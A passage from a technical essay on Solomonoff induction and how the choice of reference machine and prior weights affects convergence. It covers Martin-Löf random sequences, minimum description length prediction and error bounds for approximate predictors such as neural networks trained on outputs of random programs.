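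The two approximations might come from one machine with two ways of cutting off the search, or equally from one method applied to two machines, an ordinary one and one that favors grue-like hypotheses. In the second case, the choice of machine may affect predictions forever, so convergence can't justify that choice.

If all acceptable approximations had to give probability zero to the same events, they would all rule out the same computable sequences before seeing any data, because every computable measure rules out at least one. Neth considers this incompatible with the purpose of Solomonoff's predictor, which was to detect any computable pattern without further assumptions about the world.

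A defender therefore has to choose between the universal mixtures, which converge but which nobody can run, and a computable approximation, which is usable but leaves the defender needing another answer to the charge of subjectivity. Neth adds that this is not much of a problem for subjective Bayesians, since they never expected all reasonable people to agree.

### How a defender can reply

Neth considers in detail the reply that someone could claim to hold the uncomputable prior and use the approximations only to calculate, much as we use a decimal for π without believing that π equals it. The approximations could then diverge without the person's real probabilities diverging. Neth doubts that a physical agent can hold an uncomputable prior, because it seems able to represent and act on only a computable one. The answer depends on what it takes to have a particular prior, which Neth leaves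 open.

A defender also can't escape Putnam's argument by letting the computing time grow with the data, instead of settling on a single approximation, if a program decides how long to work on each forecast. For any given string, the approximations approach the universal mixture's value as the computing time increases, but the forecasts together still form one computable predictor, to which the argument applies. To escape it, the defender would have to wait for a length of time that no program could specify in advance.

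A more promising reply gives up some generality. Suppose both approximations are mixtures that give positive weight to every hypothesis on a common list, such as the sources whose probabilities a program can calculate within a certain time. If the true source is on the list, both mixtures converge to its forecasts, whichever machine supplied their weights, so they eventually agree. This reply requires the kind of substantive assumption that Neth says a defender needs. But Solomonoff's own convergence theorem already assumes that the source is computable, and assuming that its probabilities can also be calculated reasonably quickly is a stronger assumption of the same kind.

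This reply makes convergence conditional on the common list, but the early forecasts still depend on the machine. A defender who wants to justify those forecasts needs an argument about the machine itself.

### Looking for a preferred machine

The physicist Markus Müller tried in 2010 to eliminate the choice of reference language by mathematics alone. He reasoned that an unnatural machine should be hard to emulate. If we feed random bits to a universal machine, they may at some point form a codeword that makes it emulate another machine, which may in turn come to emulate a third, and so on. Müller looked for a stationary distribution over machines, a set of probabilities that one more round of random emulation leaves unchanged. This would give each machine a weight that didn't depend on the starting machine. He proved that no such distribution exists for the set of all universal machines.

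If A emulates B after reading a certain codeword, then A with its output flipped from the eleventh symbol on emulates B with the same flip after reading the same codeword. Flipping every machine this way therefore leaves all the emulation probabilities unchanged. Every universal machine can reach every other, so there can be at most one stationary distribution, and it would have to give U and its flipped version the same positive probability. The same holds for flips that start at the twelfth symbol, the thirteenth and so on. Infinitely many machines would then have equal positive probabilities, which can't sum to 1, so no stationary distribution exists.

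Leike and Hutter wrote five years later that no answer was in sight. In recent work, Müller and McQueen use algorithmic probability in a theory of what observers should expect to experience, and they count a claim as a prediction only if it holds for every universal machine. On every such machine, the probability of another 1 approaches 1 as a run of ones grows, so this counts as a prediction. The probability after exactly ten ones doesn't count, because it depends on the machine.

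McQueen and Müller add that we must not change machines as the data come in. Otherwise, at each step we could switch to the machine whose flip starts at the next symbol, and the probability of another 1 would stay close to zero however long the run of 1s became. Their approach is consistent, but it gives no guidance to someone who must forecast from ten observations.

In 2009, Hutter listed the identification of "natural" Turing machines as an open problem. One possible test is whether languages have short translators into one another, as we might expect of everyday programming languages. This test can identify a family of similar languages, but not which family is the natural one, because the flipped versions of those languages have translators of exactly the same lengths, by the same symmetry. The choice within a family matters less. If all the translators between its members are at most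 100 bits long, switching from one member to another adds no more than about 69 to the bound on the cumulative error.

### A prior over machines

Someone who can't choose between machines might average over them. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* does this with a hyperprior, a set of prior weights H for the universal machines U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on. The probability of a string x is then

H(U₁) M₁(x) + H(U₂) M₂(x) + H(U₃) M₃(x) + …,

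where Mᵢ is the program sum for Uᵢ. Averaging seems to reduce the influence of any single odd machine, but the main theorem shows that it doesn't reduce our freedom to choose the forecasts. The averaged predictors are exactly the same class as the ordinary universal mixtures.

An average of universal mixtures gives positive weight to every hypothesis, so it is also a universal mixture, and some single machine would produce it.

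For the other half, take any ordinary universal mixture ξ, however strange, and any average c over the machines. Since c is lower semicomputable, it is already one of the hypotheses in ξ and has some positive weight there. Remove a small amount δ of that weight and rescale what is left to get a new universal mixture ξ′. Then

ξ = (1 − δ) ξ′ + δ c.

But ξ′ belongs to some universal machine, so it is already one of the terms in our average. We can therefore write ξ as an average over machines by giving ξ′ an extra weight of 1 − δ and multiplying all the weights in c by δ. This means we can still get any of the gruesome predictors by giving nearly all the weight to one unsuitable machine.

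No program can recognise all and only the universal machines, so we might not know which ones to average over. The theorem shows that the list can also contain machines that aren't universal. We get the same class of predictors as long as every universal mixture appears and all the weights are positive and lower semicomputable. For Hutter's open problem, this means that averaging over all machines and leaving the weights free isn't enough to favour natural machines. We have to restrict the weights or exclude some machines.

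*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* is more useful when the data consist of many separate sequences from the same source, because the predictor can keep what it has learned about the machines from one sequence to the next. If a machine V has weight H(V), the predictor's total log loss over all the sequences exceeds V's by at most log2(1/H(V)) bits.

Suppose H(V) is 2^-1000 and there are 100 sequences. The hierarchical predictor loses at most 1,000 bits more than V in total, or 10 bits per sequence. A predictor that starts afresh with U each time, and needs a 1,000-bit translator for V, has a bound of 1,000 bits per sequence. Enough data can thus correct a bad choice of language, even without a hyperprior. If we join sequences of known length end to end, the ordinary mixture includes the hypothesis that each sequence comes independently from M_V, so the ordinary predictor also has to learn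 V's language only once. The hierarchical version has the advantage that its forecasts don't depend on the order of the sequences.

The predictions now depend on the hyperprior instead of the machine, as the paper acknowledges. We could put a further prior over hyperpriors, but by the same reasoning we would get the same class of predictors again.

### One agreed machine and separate background knowledge

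Ebtekar and colleagues try to make the choice of machine unimportant. They propose that everyone agree on one minimal machine U and record each predictor's background knowledge separately. They call U a "Schelling point", an option that people can settle on because it stands out. U has an extra input tape containing the background knowledge b, which might include programming languages, data and the contents of the internet. M^b(x) is the probability that U prints something beginning with x when its program is chosen by coin flips and it can read b.

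Description length now measures how long a program must be to produce something from the starting point b. The program for the text of *Hamlet* is long if it has to write everything out, shorter if b contains a decompression program, and a one-line command if b gives access to a copy online. Similarly, if b begins with a list of interpreters for other programming languages, a program can select one by its number. In the code that Ebtekar and colleagues use for whole numbers, selecting the thousandth interpreter takes 19 bits, plus a fixed number of bits for the instruction to look it up. Writing out a full translator might take 1,000 bits or more.

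They then compare M^b with any rival predictor. Let r be the rival's code, and let M^(b,r) be the predictor that has both b and r as background. On any data x,

log loss of M^b ≤ log loss of the rival + log2(M^(b,r)(x) / M^b(x)) + constant.

The middle term on the right is the number of bits we would save on x by adding the rival's code to our background knowledge. Once that code is available, a fixed short program can run the rival, so M^(b,r)(x) is at least a constant times the rival's probability for x. Taking logarithms gives the inequality.

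The rival can do much better only if its code contains information about the data that b lacks. A further theorem limits how much of this a designer can add. If someone starts from the same background and writes a 200-bit program that generates the rival's code, perhaps using coin tosses, the middle term is on average at most 200 bits plus a constant. A rival that happens to contain next year's sports results could do better by far more, but nobody has a reliable way to write one today.

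This is a better argument for the weights than an appeal to simplicity, because it compares the predictor only with alternatives that someone could use. But as Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the forecasts are likely to be right. The gruesome languages illustrate why. If b contained only flipped languages, M^b would probably expect the ones to stop after ten, and the theorem would still guarantee that no predictor easily reached from b does much better.

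The choice of machine also still matters to some extent. When b is finite, an ordinary reference machine with b built in gives the same forecasts without the extra tape. The constants also depend on U. For the machine that copies its input unless the first 1,000 bits are all 0, the constant could be about 1,000 bits. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that we can choose U to keep the constants small, for example by giving short codes to the machines used in their proofs. They would also want U to be easy to build from simple physical processes. These are sensible conditions to agree on, but the theorem doesn't prove that people who reject them are wrong.

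Even people who agree on U and know the same facts can make different forecasts, depending on which facts they put in b and which they treat as part of the sequence. Suppose we have already seen n ones. If they are part of the sequence, the probability that the next symbol is 0 goes to zero as n grows. If we put them in b and start a new sequence, the probability that it begins with 0 never falls below some fixed positive number, because a short program can always ignore b and print a 0. Ebtekar and colleagues explain that the first arrangement is meant for predicting the old and new symbols well together, and the second for predicting the new symbols alone.

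### When the predictor also acts

A pure predictor sees the next symbol whatever it forecasts, but an agent's actions affect what it observes, so it may never gather the data that would correct a bad prior. Leike and Hutter show this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses actions to maximise its expected reward under a universal mixture of environments. For any computable policy, they construct a universal mixture that gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. While the agent follows the policy, its observations fit this environment as well as they fit the ordinary mixture, so the environment's weight never falls. If that weight starts at 99 per cent, deviating can bring at most 1 per cent of the maximum reward on average, so the agent follows the policy whenever it expects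 more than that from doing so. Leike and Hutter also prove that, for an agent with a finite lifetime, every policy has some universal mixture under which it is the only optimal one.

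## Sequences on which convergence depends on the mixture

An unsuitable reference machine can delay a universal mixture's convergence, but the convergence theorem still guarantees that the forecasts converge with probability 1. They can fail to converge on a set of sequences with total probability zero, and this set can differ between mixtures. The weights may therefore affect whether a predictor converges on a given sequence, as well as how fast.

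If a fair coin generates the data, every individual infinite sequence has probability zero, so the theorem doesn't establish convergence on any particular one. Some failures to converge are harmless. If the coin happened to produce zeros forever, the mixture would reasonably come to predict zeros instead of forecasting 1/2. If all the exceptions were like this, the mixture would converge to the true probabilities on every sequence that looks like typical output of the source.

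### What counts as a random sequence

In 1966 the logician Per Martin-Löf made "looks like typical output" precise. A sequence is Martin-Löf random relative to a computable measure μ if it passes every test for unusual patterns that a program can carry out. For a fair coin, one such test is whether the share of 1s approaches one half. Levin found an equivalent definition that uses the universal predictor M. The sequence is random relative to μ if there is a constant c such that, for every n,

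M(first n symbols) ≤ c × μ(first n symbols).

A sequence is random relative to μ if M's log loss on it never falls more than a fixed number of bits, c, below that of μ. On an endless run of zeros, the fair-coin hypothesis has lost n bits after n zeros while M's loss stays bounded, so the run is not random relative to the coin. Any universal mixture can replace M here, because universal mixtures dominate one another and changing the mixture only changes c. The set of sequences that are random relative to μ has μ-probability 1.

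Li and Vitányi's textbook stated that M converges to μ on all of these sequences. Hutter noticed that the proof assumed, without argument, that the ratio M/μ approaches a limit on each of them. In *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal A Priori Probability* (Hutter, 2003), he asked whether the textbook result was true.

He also showed that dominance alone doesn't settle the question. Suppose a mixture contains only two coins, which give 1 with probability 1/4 and 1/2. Let r be the first coin's probability for the data so far divided by the second's. Each 1 multiplies r by 1/2 and each 0 multiplies it by 3/2. We build a sequence by appending a 1 whenever r is above 1 and a 0 otherwise, which keeps r between 1/2 and 3/2. If we judge randomness by this mixture instead of M, the sequence is random relative to both coins, because the mixture never gives the data a much higher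 probability than either coin does. But if the coins start with equal weights, the mixture's forecast for a 1 always stays between 0.35 and 0.42, so it converges to neither coin's probability. Hutter proved that this can't happen if the mixture contains coins with biases arbitrarily close to every number between 0 and 1. Both kinds of mixture dominate all their hypotheses, so dominance can't explain the difference.

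### A universal mixture that fails

Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, found a universal mixture that fails to converge on at least one random sequence. They published a first version of the result in 2004.

The construction builds a sequence α from a universal mixture M, one symbol at a time. The n-th symbol is 0 if M assigns probability at most 2^-n to the string so far followed by a 0, and 1 otherwise. M's probability for the first n symbols of α then never exceeds 2^-n. When the n-th symbol is 1, the string ending in 0 has probability above 2^-n, and the two possible continuations together have at most 2^-(n-1), so the string ending in 1 has less than 2^-n. A fair coin gives the first n symbols probability exactly 2^-n, so M never assigns them a higher probability than the coin does, which makes α random relative to the coin.

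No program can compute α, but a program can approximate it from below. As the approximations to M rise, some continuations with 0 turn out to be too probable, and the program changes those symbols to 1. If we read the sequence as a binary fraction, the approximations to α never decrease.

This makes it possible to add a troublesome hypothesis, ν, which spreads probability evenly over the fractions from 0 to α and gives none to those above α. For illustration, suppose α were 0.7, which is 0.1011… in binary. After the first 1, the fraction must lie between 0.5 and 1, but ν gives probability only to fractions up to 0.7. These all lie in the lower half of that range, so ν correctly predicts with certainty that the next symbol is 0. It also predicts every other 0 in α with certainty, whereas the fair coin gives each a probability of 1/2. At each 1 in α, ν gives the correct symbol a probability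 below 1/2.

A mixture with weight 8/9 on ν and 1/9 on M is still universal, because M gives every hypothesis a positive weight. A random sequence such as α continues with 0 and then 1 at a quarter of all positions. Just before such a 0, ν's probability for the data is at least a quarter of M's, so ν has at least two thirds of the posterior weight and the mixture gives the 0 a probability of at least 2/3. Each of these forecasts adds at least 1/18 to the squared error, so the total on α is infinite.

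Although the mixture keeps making wrong forecasts on α forever, its log loss stays within a constant of the fair coin's. Neither M nor ν gives the first n symbols a probability above 2^-n, so the mixture loses at least n bits, and by dominance it loses at most n bits plus a constant. Its losses on the ones offset its gains from expecting the zeros.

An arbitrarily small addition to M can also destroy convergence. Hutter and Muchnik add a small amount of a hypothesis whose probability on α, divided by the coin's, keeps moving between 1 and 1/2. If the corresponding ratio for M approaches a limit, the ratio for the new mixture can't. So at least one of the two mixtures must fail to converge on α, though we can't tell which from this argument.

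### Why changing the weights doesn't help

*On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) shows that for every universal mixture, whatever its weights, there is a sequence that is random relative to the fair coin and on which the forecasts don't converge to 1/2. Convergence on every random sequence therefore can't be a reason to prefer some weights over others.

Their first proof uses the leak of probability that every universal mixture has. For the same α as before, one hypothesis on M's list copies M along α but gives no probability to a 1 wherever α has a 0. A program can approximate this hypothesis from below, because it can confirm that a continuation with 0 has passed the 2^-n threshold before allowing a 1. The hypothesis agrees with M about the data seen so far, so its posterior weight along α never falls. Its missing probability for a 1 therefore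 makes M's forecasts for 0 and 1 add up to less than 1 by at least a fixed amount at every 0 in α. This happens infinitely often, so the two forecasts can't both approach 1/2.

Rescaling would close this gap, so the proof doesn't show that the rescaled forecasts fail. Lattimore and Hutter's second theorem, which is harder, shows that M's forecast for the symbol that actually comes next, taken alone, also fails to converge to 1/2. Their proof assumes that this forecast does converge and removes half of ν's weight from M. The new mixture then gives some of the 1s in α slightly too much probability. As a result, long beginnings of α could be described in fewer bits than they contain, which is impossible for a random sequence.

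The fault also occurs with measures other than the fair coin. *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) extends Hutter and Muchnik's argument, and one of Lattimore and Hutter's, to any computable measure that satisfies a certain boundedness condition.

The theorem leaves open whether a dominating semimeasure that isn't a universal mixture could converge on all random sequences. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) had already raised the possibility of a universal semimeasure that does so, and Lattimore and Hutter show that it can't be a mixture. Wood and colleagues left open whether the extra structure of a mixture is useful for prediction, but it doesn't help with this kind of convergence.

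### Mixing only nearly-measures

Hutter and Muchnik fix this by changing the list of hypotheses to include only "nearly-measures". A nearly-measure is either a proper measure or a function that behaves like one up to some length n, starts with a total probability above 1 − 1/n, and gives zero to all longer strings.

A program can convert the full list of semimeasures into a list of nearly-measures. It uses a semimeasure's probabilities for strings of length n only after finding that they add up to more than 1 − 1/n. A proper measure passes this check at every length. In the example with α = 0.7, the probabilities under ν add up to 0.7, which is enough for n = 3 but not for n = 4, so ν contributes nothing from the fourth symbol on. Dividing ν by 0.7 would turn it into a proper measure, but no program can do this for the actual α, because programs can only approach α from below.

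For every computable measure μ, the mixture W of all nearly-measures converges to μ on every sequence that is random relative to μ. Each hypothesis that leaks probability eventually drops out of the mixture, and on a random sequence the leaking hypotheses that remain have a vanishing share of the total. W's forecasts then approach those of a mixture containing only computable measures, and Hutter and Muchnik prove that this mixture converges to μ.

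The proof also restricts the weights. The i-th hypothesis gets weight i^-6 × 2^-i, which falls much faster than the universal weights. No program can decide which hypotheses are proper measures, so the proof has to allow up to k bits for a list of which of the first k are. These bits can multiply an error bound by 2^k, and the weights have to fall fast enough to cancel that factor.

The log-loss bound for W is therefore much weaker. For a hypothesis at position 1,000, it is about 1,060 bits, compared with about 20 bits plus a constant for universal weights. W is not a nearly-measure, so it isn't on its own list and can't correct its weights as a universal mixture can. Hutter and Muchnik also do not establish how fast W approaches the mixture of genuine measures on an individual random sequence.

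W is lower semicomputable and dominates every computable measure, but it doesn't dominate every lower semicomputable semimeasure. How much this matters depends on what we think generates the data. Sterkenburg finds it more natural to assume that the source is a computable measure than a lower semicomputable semimeasure. On that assumption, leaving out the semimeasures that are not measures loses little of interest, though the slower error bounds are still a good reason to prefer a universal mixture in practice.

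### Predictors that never come to agree

According to a theorem in Sterkenburg's *Universal Prediction* (2018), for any two Solomonoff-Levin predictors (the predictors that universal mixtures define), there are sequences on which their forecasts don't converge to each other.

The statement needs an exception for some closely related pairs. Suppose we mix M equally with a hypothesis that assigns the same probabilities as M to sequences beginning with 0 and zero probability to sequences beginning with 1. The new mixture is universal, and its first forecast differs from M's. All its later forecasts match M's, because the only change is to halve the probability of every string that begins with 1.

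On the sequence α, the forecasts of two mixtures can differ indefinitely. In the mixture that gives ν a weight of 8/9, M's share keeps the forecast for a 1 above some fixed positive number, even where ν rules out a 1. A second mixture can give ν so much weight that its forecast for a 1 is less than half that number just before each 0 that is followed by a 1. The two forecasts therefore differ by more than half that number at a quarter of all steps, however long the sequence.

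This is compatible with merging of opinions, which guarantees agreement only with probability 1. The sequences on which two universal mixtures disagree forever have probability zero under every computable measure, so none of them is computable. Neth's computable approximations are different, since one can give positive probability to a sequence to which another gives probability zero.

Sterkenburg also finds it harder to say that each predictor is certain of eventual agreement when the predictors are semimeasures.

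### How much the exceptions matter

The failure on α hardly matters when forecasting real coin tosses. The chance that the tosses still match α before the n-th forecast is 2^-(n-1), so on average only two forecasts are made while they match. Once the tosses depart from α, ν either drops out of the mixture or forecasts 1/2, as the coin does. A weight of 8/9 on ν can therefore keep the forecasts wrong forever on α, but it misleads the mixture only briefly on nearly all other sequences.

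Hutter and Muchnik also prove that large errors are rare in general. They measure the error at each step by the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the predicted and true probabilities. If w is the weight of the true hypothesis, the chance that the total error over all steps exceeds ln(1/w) + c is at most e^(-c/2). For c = 20, this bound is about 1 in 22,000.

A program with an oracle for the halting problem could compute α and therefore test for it. Lattimore and Hutter cite a result by Kenshi Miyabe that every universal semimeasure converges on all "2-random" sequences, meaning those that pass even the tests available to programs with such an oracle. These sequences have total probability 1 under the fair coin. A failure like the one on α thus requires data that a program with the oracle can distinguish from coin tosses but no ordinary program can.

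A more practical limitation is that universal mixtures can overestimate the probability of rare events. In an example from Hutter and Muchnik, the source outputs a 1 at step n with probability 1/(2n³), and it outputs zeros forever with probability 0.45. On the all-zeros sequence, every universal mixture, whatever its weights, gives a 1 at step n a probability of at least a constant times 1/n². The difference between the mixture's probability and the true one goes to zero, as the convergence theorem requires, but their ratio grows at least in proportion to n. Someone who bought insurance against a 1 at prices based on these forecasts would overpay by an ever larger factor.

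The argument for taking the exceptions on random sequences more seriously is that "probability zero" here means zero under computable measures. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature doesn't share statisticians' computational limits, as far as he knows. If the source isn't computable, we can't dismiss a sequence like α as infinitely improbable. But without a computable source, Solomonoff's convergence theorem no longer applies, which is a much larger loss than the failures on α.

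## Predictors that approximate the mixture or pick one hypothesis

The failures in the previous section occur only on sequences that no program can produce. A more ordinary problem is that nobody predicts with the exact mixture, because it is slow to compute for a long list of hypotheses and impossible to compute for the full universal list. People instead pick one hypothesis or approximate the mixture, for example with a trained neural network. With the exact mixture, a small prior weight adds little error, because the cumulative error is at most ln(1/w), where w is the weight of the true hypothesis. With either substitute, the cumulative error can grow in proportion to 1/w.

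### Predicting with the single best hypothesis

After a string x, minimum description length (MDL) prediction picks the hypothesis ν with the largest value of wν(x), its prior weight times the probability it gave the data. This is the same as picking the smallest total of

log2(1/w) + log2(1/ν(x)),

the bits needed to describe the hypothesis plus the bits needed to describe the data with its help. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, analyse the method for any countable list and any positive weights.

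Poland and Hutter distinguish two ways of forecasting with MDL. Static MDL picks one hypothesis based on the data so far and uses its forecast. Dynamic MDL picks a hypothesis separately for each possible continuation. If ϱ(x) is the largest value of wν(x) over all hypotheses ν, dynamic MDL's forecast for the symbol b is ϱ(xb)/ϱ(x). The forecasts for 0 and 1 may come from different hypotheses and add up to more than 1, so we rescale them. Static MDL takes less computation and is much more common. Poland and Hutter point out that training a neural network with a penalty against overfitting, then predicting with that one network, is roughly static MDL.

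If the true hypothesis is on the list, the predictions of both versions of MDL converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. The cumulative error is at most 1/w + ln(1/w) for dynamic MDL and 21/w for static MDL, where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis.

For dynamic MDL we can see where the 1/w comes from. Before rescaling, the log loss is no worse than the mixture's bound, because ϱ(x) is at least wμ(x) for the true hypothesis μ. Rescaling adds a loss at each string x of at most

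(ϱ(x0) + ϱ(x1) − ϱ(x)) / ϱ(x).

If the hypotheses are measures, the numerators for all strings up to any length add up to at most 1, since each term cancels against one at the next length. But the expected loss multiplies each numerator by μ(x)/ϱ(x), which can be as large as 1/w.

In Poland and Hutter's example of a large error, the true sequence is an endless run of ones. The N hypotheses are "all ones" and N − 1 others in which the ones stop after 0, 1, 2, … or N − 2 symbols. Each has weight 1/N. At each of the first N − 1 steps, one surviving hypothesis predicts a 0 and the others predict a 1. Dynamic MDL compares only the best hypothesis on each side. These have equal weights, so it assigns probability 1/2 to a 1 at each of these steps, and its cumulative error is (N − 1)/2, or about 512 when N is 1,024. The mixture adds up the weights on each side, so after k ones it assigns a probability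 of only 1/(N − k) to a 0, and its cumulative error stays below 1.3 for every N.

Static MDL can do even worse here. Suppose we make each break very slightly heavier than the next and "all ones" the lightest. Static MDL then always picks the break due at that moment, so it makes N − 1 wrong predictions in a row, each time predicting a 0 with certainty.

In the earlier schemes A and B, "all ones" had a weight of 1/2, so static MDL would pick it after the first 1 and make no errors on an endless run. But if a 0 followed 20 ones, static MDL would have given it a probability of zero and would incur infinite log loss. Dynamic MDL would lose about 21 bits in scheme A, the same as the mixture.

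A predictor can also use the weights only to pick hypotheses and leave them out of the forecasts. Poland and Hutter call this hybrid MDL, and its forecasts can fail to converge. Suppose the fair-coin hypothesis has weight 2/3, and the hypothesis "a 1, then fair coin tosses" has weight 1/3. If the first toss is a 1, the two hypotheses stay tied, and both forecast 1/2 from then on. But if we break the tie in favour of each in turn, the hybrid forecasts alternate between 1/4 and 1.

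### Rivals that crowd around the truth

Poland and Hutter (2006), in *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences*, show that MDL's error can be of order 1/w even on independent coin tosses.

Let the true source be a fair coin, and let the rival hypotheses be coins that give 1 with probability 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, each half as far from 1/2 as the one before. With 2^20 equally weighted coins in all, static MDL has a cumulative error of at least about 25,000, while the mixture's is at most 14. Ruling out a rival at distance d from 1/2 takes around 1/d² tosses, and each forecast made with that rival adds 2d² to the error. Every rival therefore adds roughly the same amount, however close it is to 1/2.

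Most of this error comes very late. The closest rival differs from 1/2 by 2^-1,048,576, and the number of tosses needed to rule it out has about 630,000 digits. In the first million tosses, only the first ten or so rivals contribute their full share of the error. After n tosses, the expected squared error of the next forecast is roughly log2(1/w)/n or less. Poland and Hutter consider this tolerable in practice, unlike the errors on the run of ones, which are large from the start.

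Giving the true coin more weight hardly helps, since the result still holds if its weight is twice that of each rival. What matters more is how the weights of the false coins are spread. Poland and Hutter prove that the cumulative error is of order log2(1/w), like the mixture's, if rivals close to the truth have small enough weights. For some constants a and b, any rival within 2^-k of the true probability must have a weight of at most

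2^-((k − b)/a)

once k is large enough.

Weights based on binary digits meet this condition. The probability 5/8 is 0.101 in binary, which has three digits after the point. A different binary fraction within 2^-k of 1/2 needs at least k digits, so if every fraction with k digits has a weight of at most 2^-k, any other fraction that close to 1/2 also has a weight of at most 2^-k. The constant in the proof is large, but in Poland and Hutter's simulations with such weights, the cumulative error was no more than log2(1/w).

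The universal weights, 2^-K, don't meet the condition, for the same reason that they favour breaks at round numbers. A coin that gives 1 with probability 1/2 + 2^-k is far closer to fair when k is 2^20 than when k is 20, but has nearly as much weight. Poland and Hutter's theorem gives no useful bound in this case, which leaves only the general bound of order 1/w. Universal weights are within a constant of any other weights that have a short program if we use the exact mixture, but for MDL, weights set by counting binary digits give a much better guarantee.

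### Predictors close to the mixture

Another way to avoid computing the mixture is to approximate its forecasts. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, ask how good the approximation ρ has to be. They measure its distance from the mixture ξ by relative entropy. Draw a hypothesis at random according to the prior weights, let it generate a sequence, and compare the log loss of ρ with that of ξ. The expected difference over the whole sequence is the relative entropy, and we suppose that it is at most η bits. If the true hypothesis has weight w, then

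cumulative error of ρ ≤ 1.1 × (log2(1/w) + η/w).

The table gives the bounds for η = 0.01.

| Weight of the true hypothesis | Exact mixture | Approximation, η = 0.01 | Dynamic MDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^-5 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 35 |
| 2^-10 | 6.9 | 22 | about 1,000 |
| 2^-20 | 14 | about 11,500 | about a million |
| 2^-30 | 21 | about 12 million | about a billion |

An approximation can have a small average loss and still predict very badly on sequences from a low-weight hypothesis. A hypothesis with weight 2^-20 generates only about one sequence in a million, so an approximation can lose an extra 10,000 bits on each of those and still have an average loss of only 0.01 bits over a whole sequence.

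This makes the choice of weights far more important. Raising the weight of a hypothesis from 2^-20 to 2^-10 halves the bound for the exact mixture, but divides the bound for the approximation by about 500. The same problem weakens Hutter's argument for the universal weights, which guarantees that they are lower than any rival weights with a short program by at most a constant factor. If that factor is 2^50, the bound for the exact mixture rises by 35, but the term η/w is multiplied by 2^50, or about a million billion.

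### How a rare beginning hides the errors

Li and Teng prove that the bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. Suppose the true hypothesis predicts a single sequence with certainty, and let y be the first part of that sequence. The mixture gives y a small probability q. We define ρ to make the same forecasts as the mixture, except at the N steps that follow y along the true sequence, where it gives each symbol probability 1/2.

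Replacing a forecast with 1/2 adds at most one bit of relative entropy on average when that forecast is used. When the mixture generates the data, each changed forecast is used with probability at most q, so changing N forecasts adds at most qN bits in total. We can therefore change about η/q forecasts without exceeding η. But when the true hypothesis generates the data, y always occurs, and every changed forecast adds 1/2 to the cumulative error.

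If q is 2^-20 and η is 0.01, we can change 10,485 forecasts, which gives a cumulative error of at least 5,242, a little under half of the upper bound.

This shows that the term η/w is necessary only if q is close to w, which requires other hypotheses to give y very little probability. Li and Teng use strings that begin with m ones and a zero, followed by m bits chosen so that the string has no description shorter than m bits. The true hypothesis is this string followed by zeros forever. The number of ones at the start determines the string's length, so no such string is the beginning of another, and the mixture's probability for y is at most a constant times 2^-K. The bound is therefore tight up to a constant for infinitely many hypotheses.

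We choose the hypothesis first, then choose a ρ that fails on it. The theorem therefore shows that an approximation can fail this way despite a small average loss, but not that a typical approximation does.

Li and Teng's assumption is also strong, because no computable predictor can be within a finite distance η of the full universal mixture over infinite sequences. If one were, its cumulative error would be finite on every computable sequence, but Putnam's construction gives a computable sequence on which its error is infinite. To meet the assumption with a computable predictor, we have to shorten the list of hypotheses or measure the relative entropy over a fixed number of symbols. The bound holds in both cases.

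### Average errors and a change of weights

The approximation does much better when its errors are averaged over all hypotheses, weighted by the prior. Li and Teng prove that its average error exceeds the mixture's by at most η ln 2, which is 0.007 for η = 0.01. In the example above, the extra error of about 5,242 affects a hypothesis with weight 2^-20, so it adds only 0.005 to the average.

The proof of this result uses the fact that the mixture's forecast is the posterior-weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts. For any set of numbers, the average squared distance to a given value is the average squared distance to their mean, plus the squared distance from the mean to that value. Replacing ξ by ρ therefore adds only the squared gaps between their forecasts. We couldn't get this result by averaging the earlier bound, because the average of 1/w, using the weights w, is the number of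 hypotheses, which may be infinite.

Li and Teng show that the result fails when error is measured, as Hutter and Muchnik measured it, by the squared differences between the square roots of probabilities. If "all ones" has weight 3/4 and "all zeros" has weight 1/4, the best first forecast by that measure assigns probability 0.9 to a 1. The mixture assigns it 0.75, so an approximation can improve on the mixture.

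A further theorem connects the average case with the worst case. Suppose we trained ρ for the weights w but test it with other weights, none of which is more than C times the original one. The average error then exceeds that of the exact mixture with the new weights by at most

ln 2 × (√log2(C) + √(Cη))².

| C | What we test on | Bound on the extra error, η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all hypotheses, with the original weights | 0.007 |
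| 1,000 | a family with a total weight of 1/1,000 | 28 |
| 2^20 | a single hypothesis with weight 2^-20 | 7,900 |

(The last figure improves on the 11,500 from the first theorem.) So a hypothesis with a tiny weight may still have a reasonable guarantee on average, as part of a family with a larger total weight.

Li and Teng apply the theorem to a change of reference machine. If description lengths on the two machines differ by at most c bits, C is at most 4^c. One factor of 2^c comes from the weights, and the other allows for rescaling them to sum to 1. A difference of only 10 bits gives the last row of the table.

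If c is 1,000, the bound for an exact mixture is about 1,400. With η = 0.01, the bound has 600 digits. Li and Teng say that a change of machine preserves the form of the guarantee, and acknowledge that the constants may be large. I think this means defenders of universal weights can't rely on their usual reply, that the invariance theorem limits the effect of an unsuitable machine to a constant number of bits. For an approximate predictor, the effect may be 2 to the power of that constant.

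### Networks trained on random programs

Training a neural network can produce an approximation of this kind. If we train the network to reduce its log loss on sequences drawn from the mixture, the lowest possible expected loss is the mixture's own, and the network's expected loss exceeds this by the relative entropy η. The prior weights take effect through how often each hypothesis generates a training sequence, so they don't have to be entered into the network separately.

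Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues took this approach in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). According to Li and Teng, Grau-Moya's team trained neural networks on the output of universal Turing machines, with limits on the programs' length and running time. Relaxing these limits and using larger networks and more data is supposed to bring the networks closer to universal prediction. Li and Teng call the results strong but give no figures.

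The people who generate the data thus choose the prior weights. If the programs are random bit strings, these weights again depend on the programming language. A program that is too slow contributes nothing after the time limit cuts it off, whereas a speed prior would only reduce its weight.

In 2026 Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues described this kind of training as a form of compression, in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*. They named the effect of imperfect training as an open problem, and Li and Teng's paper is a response. It also suggests some remedies:

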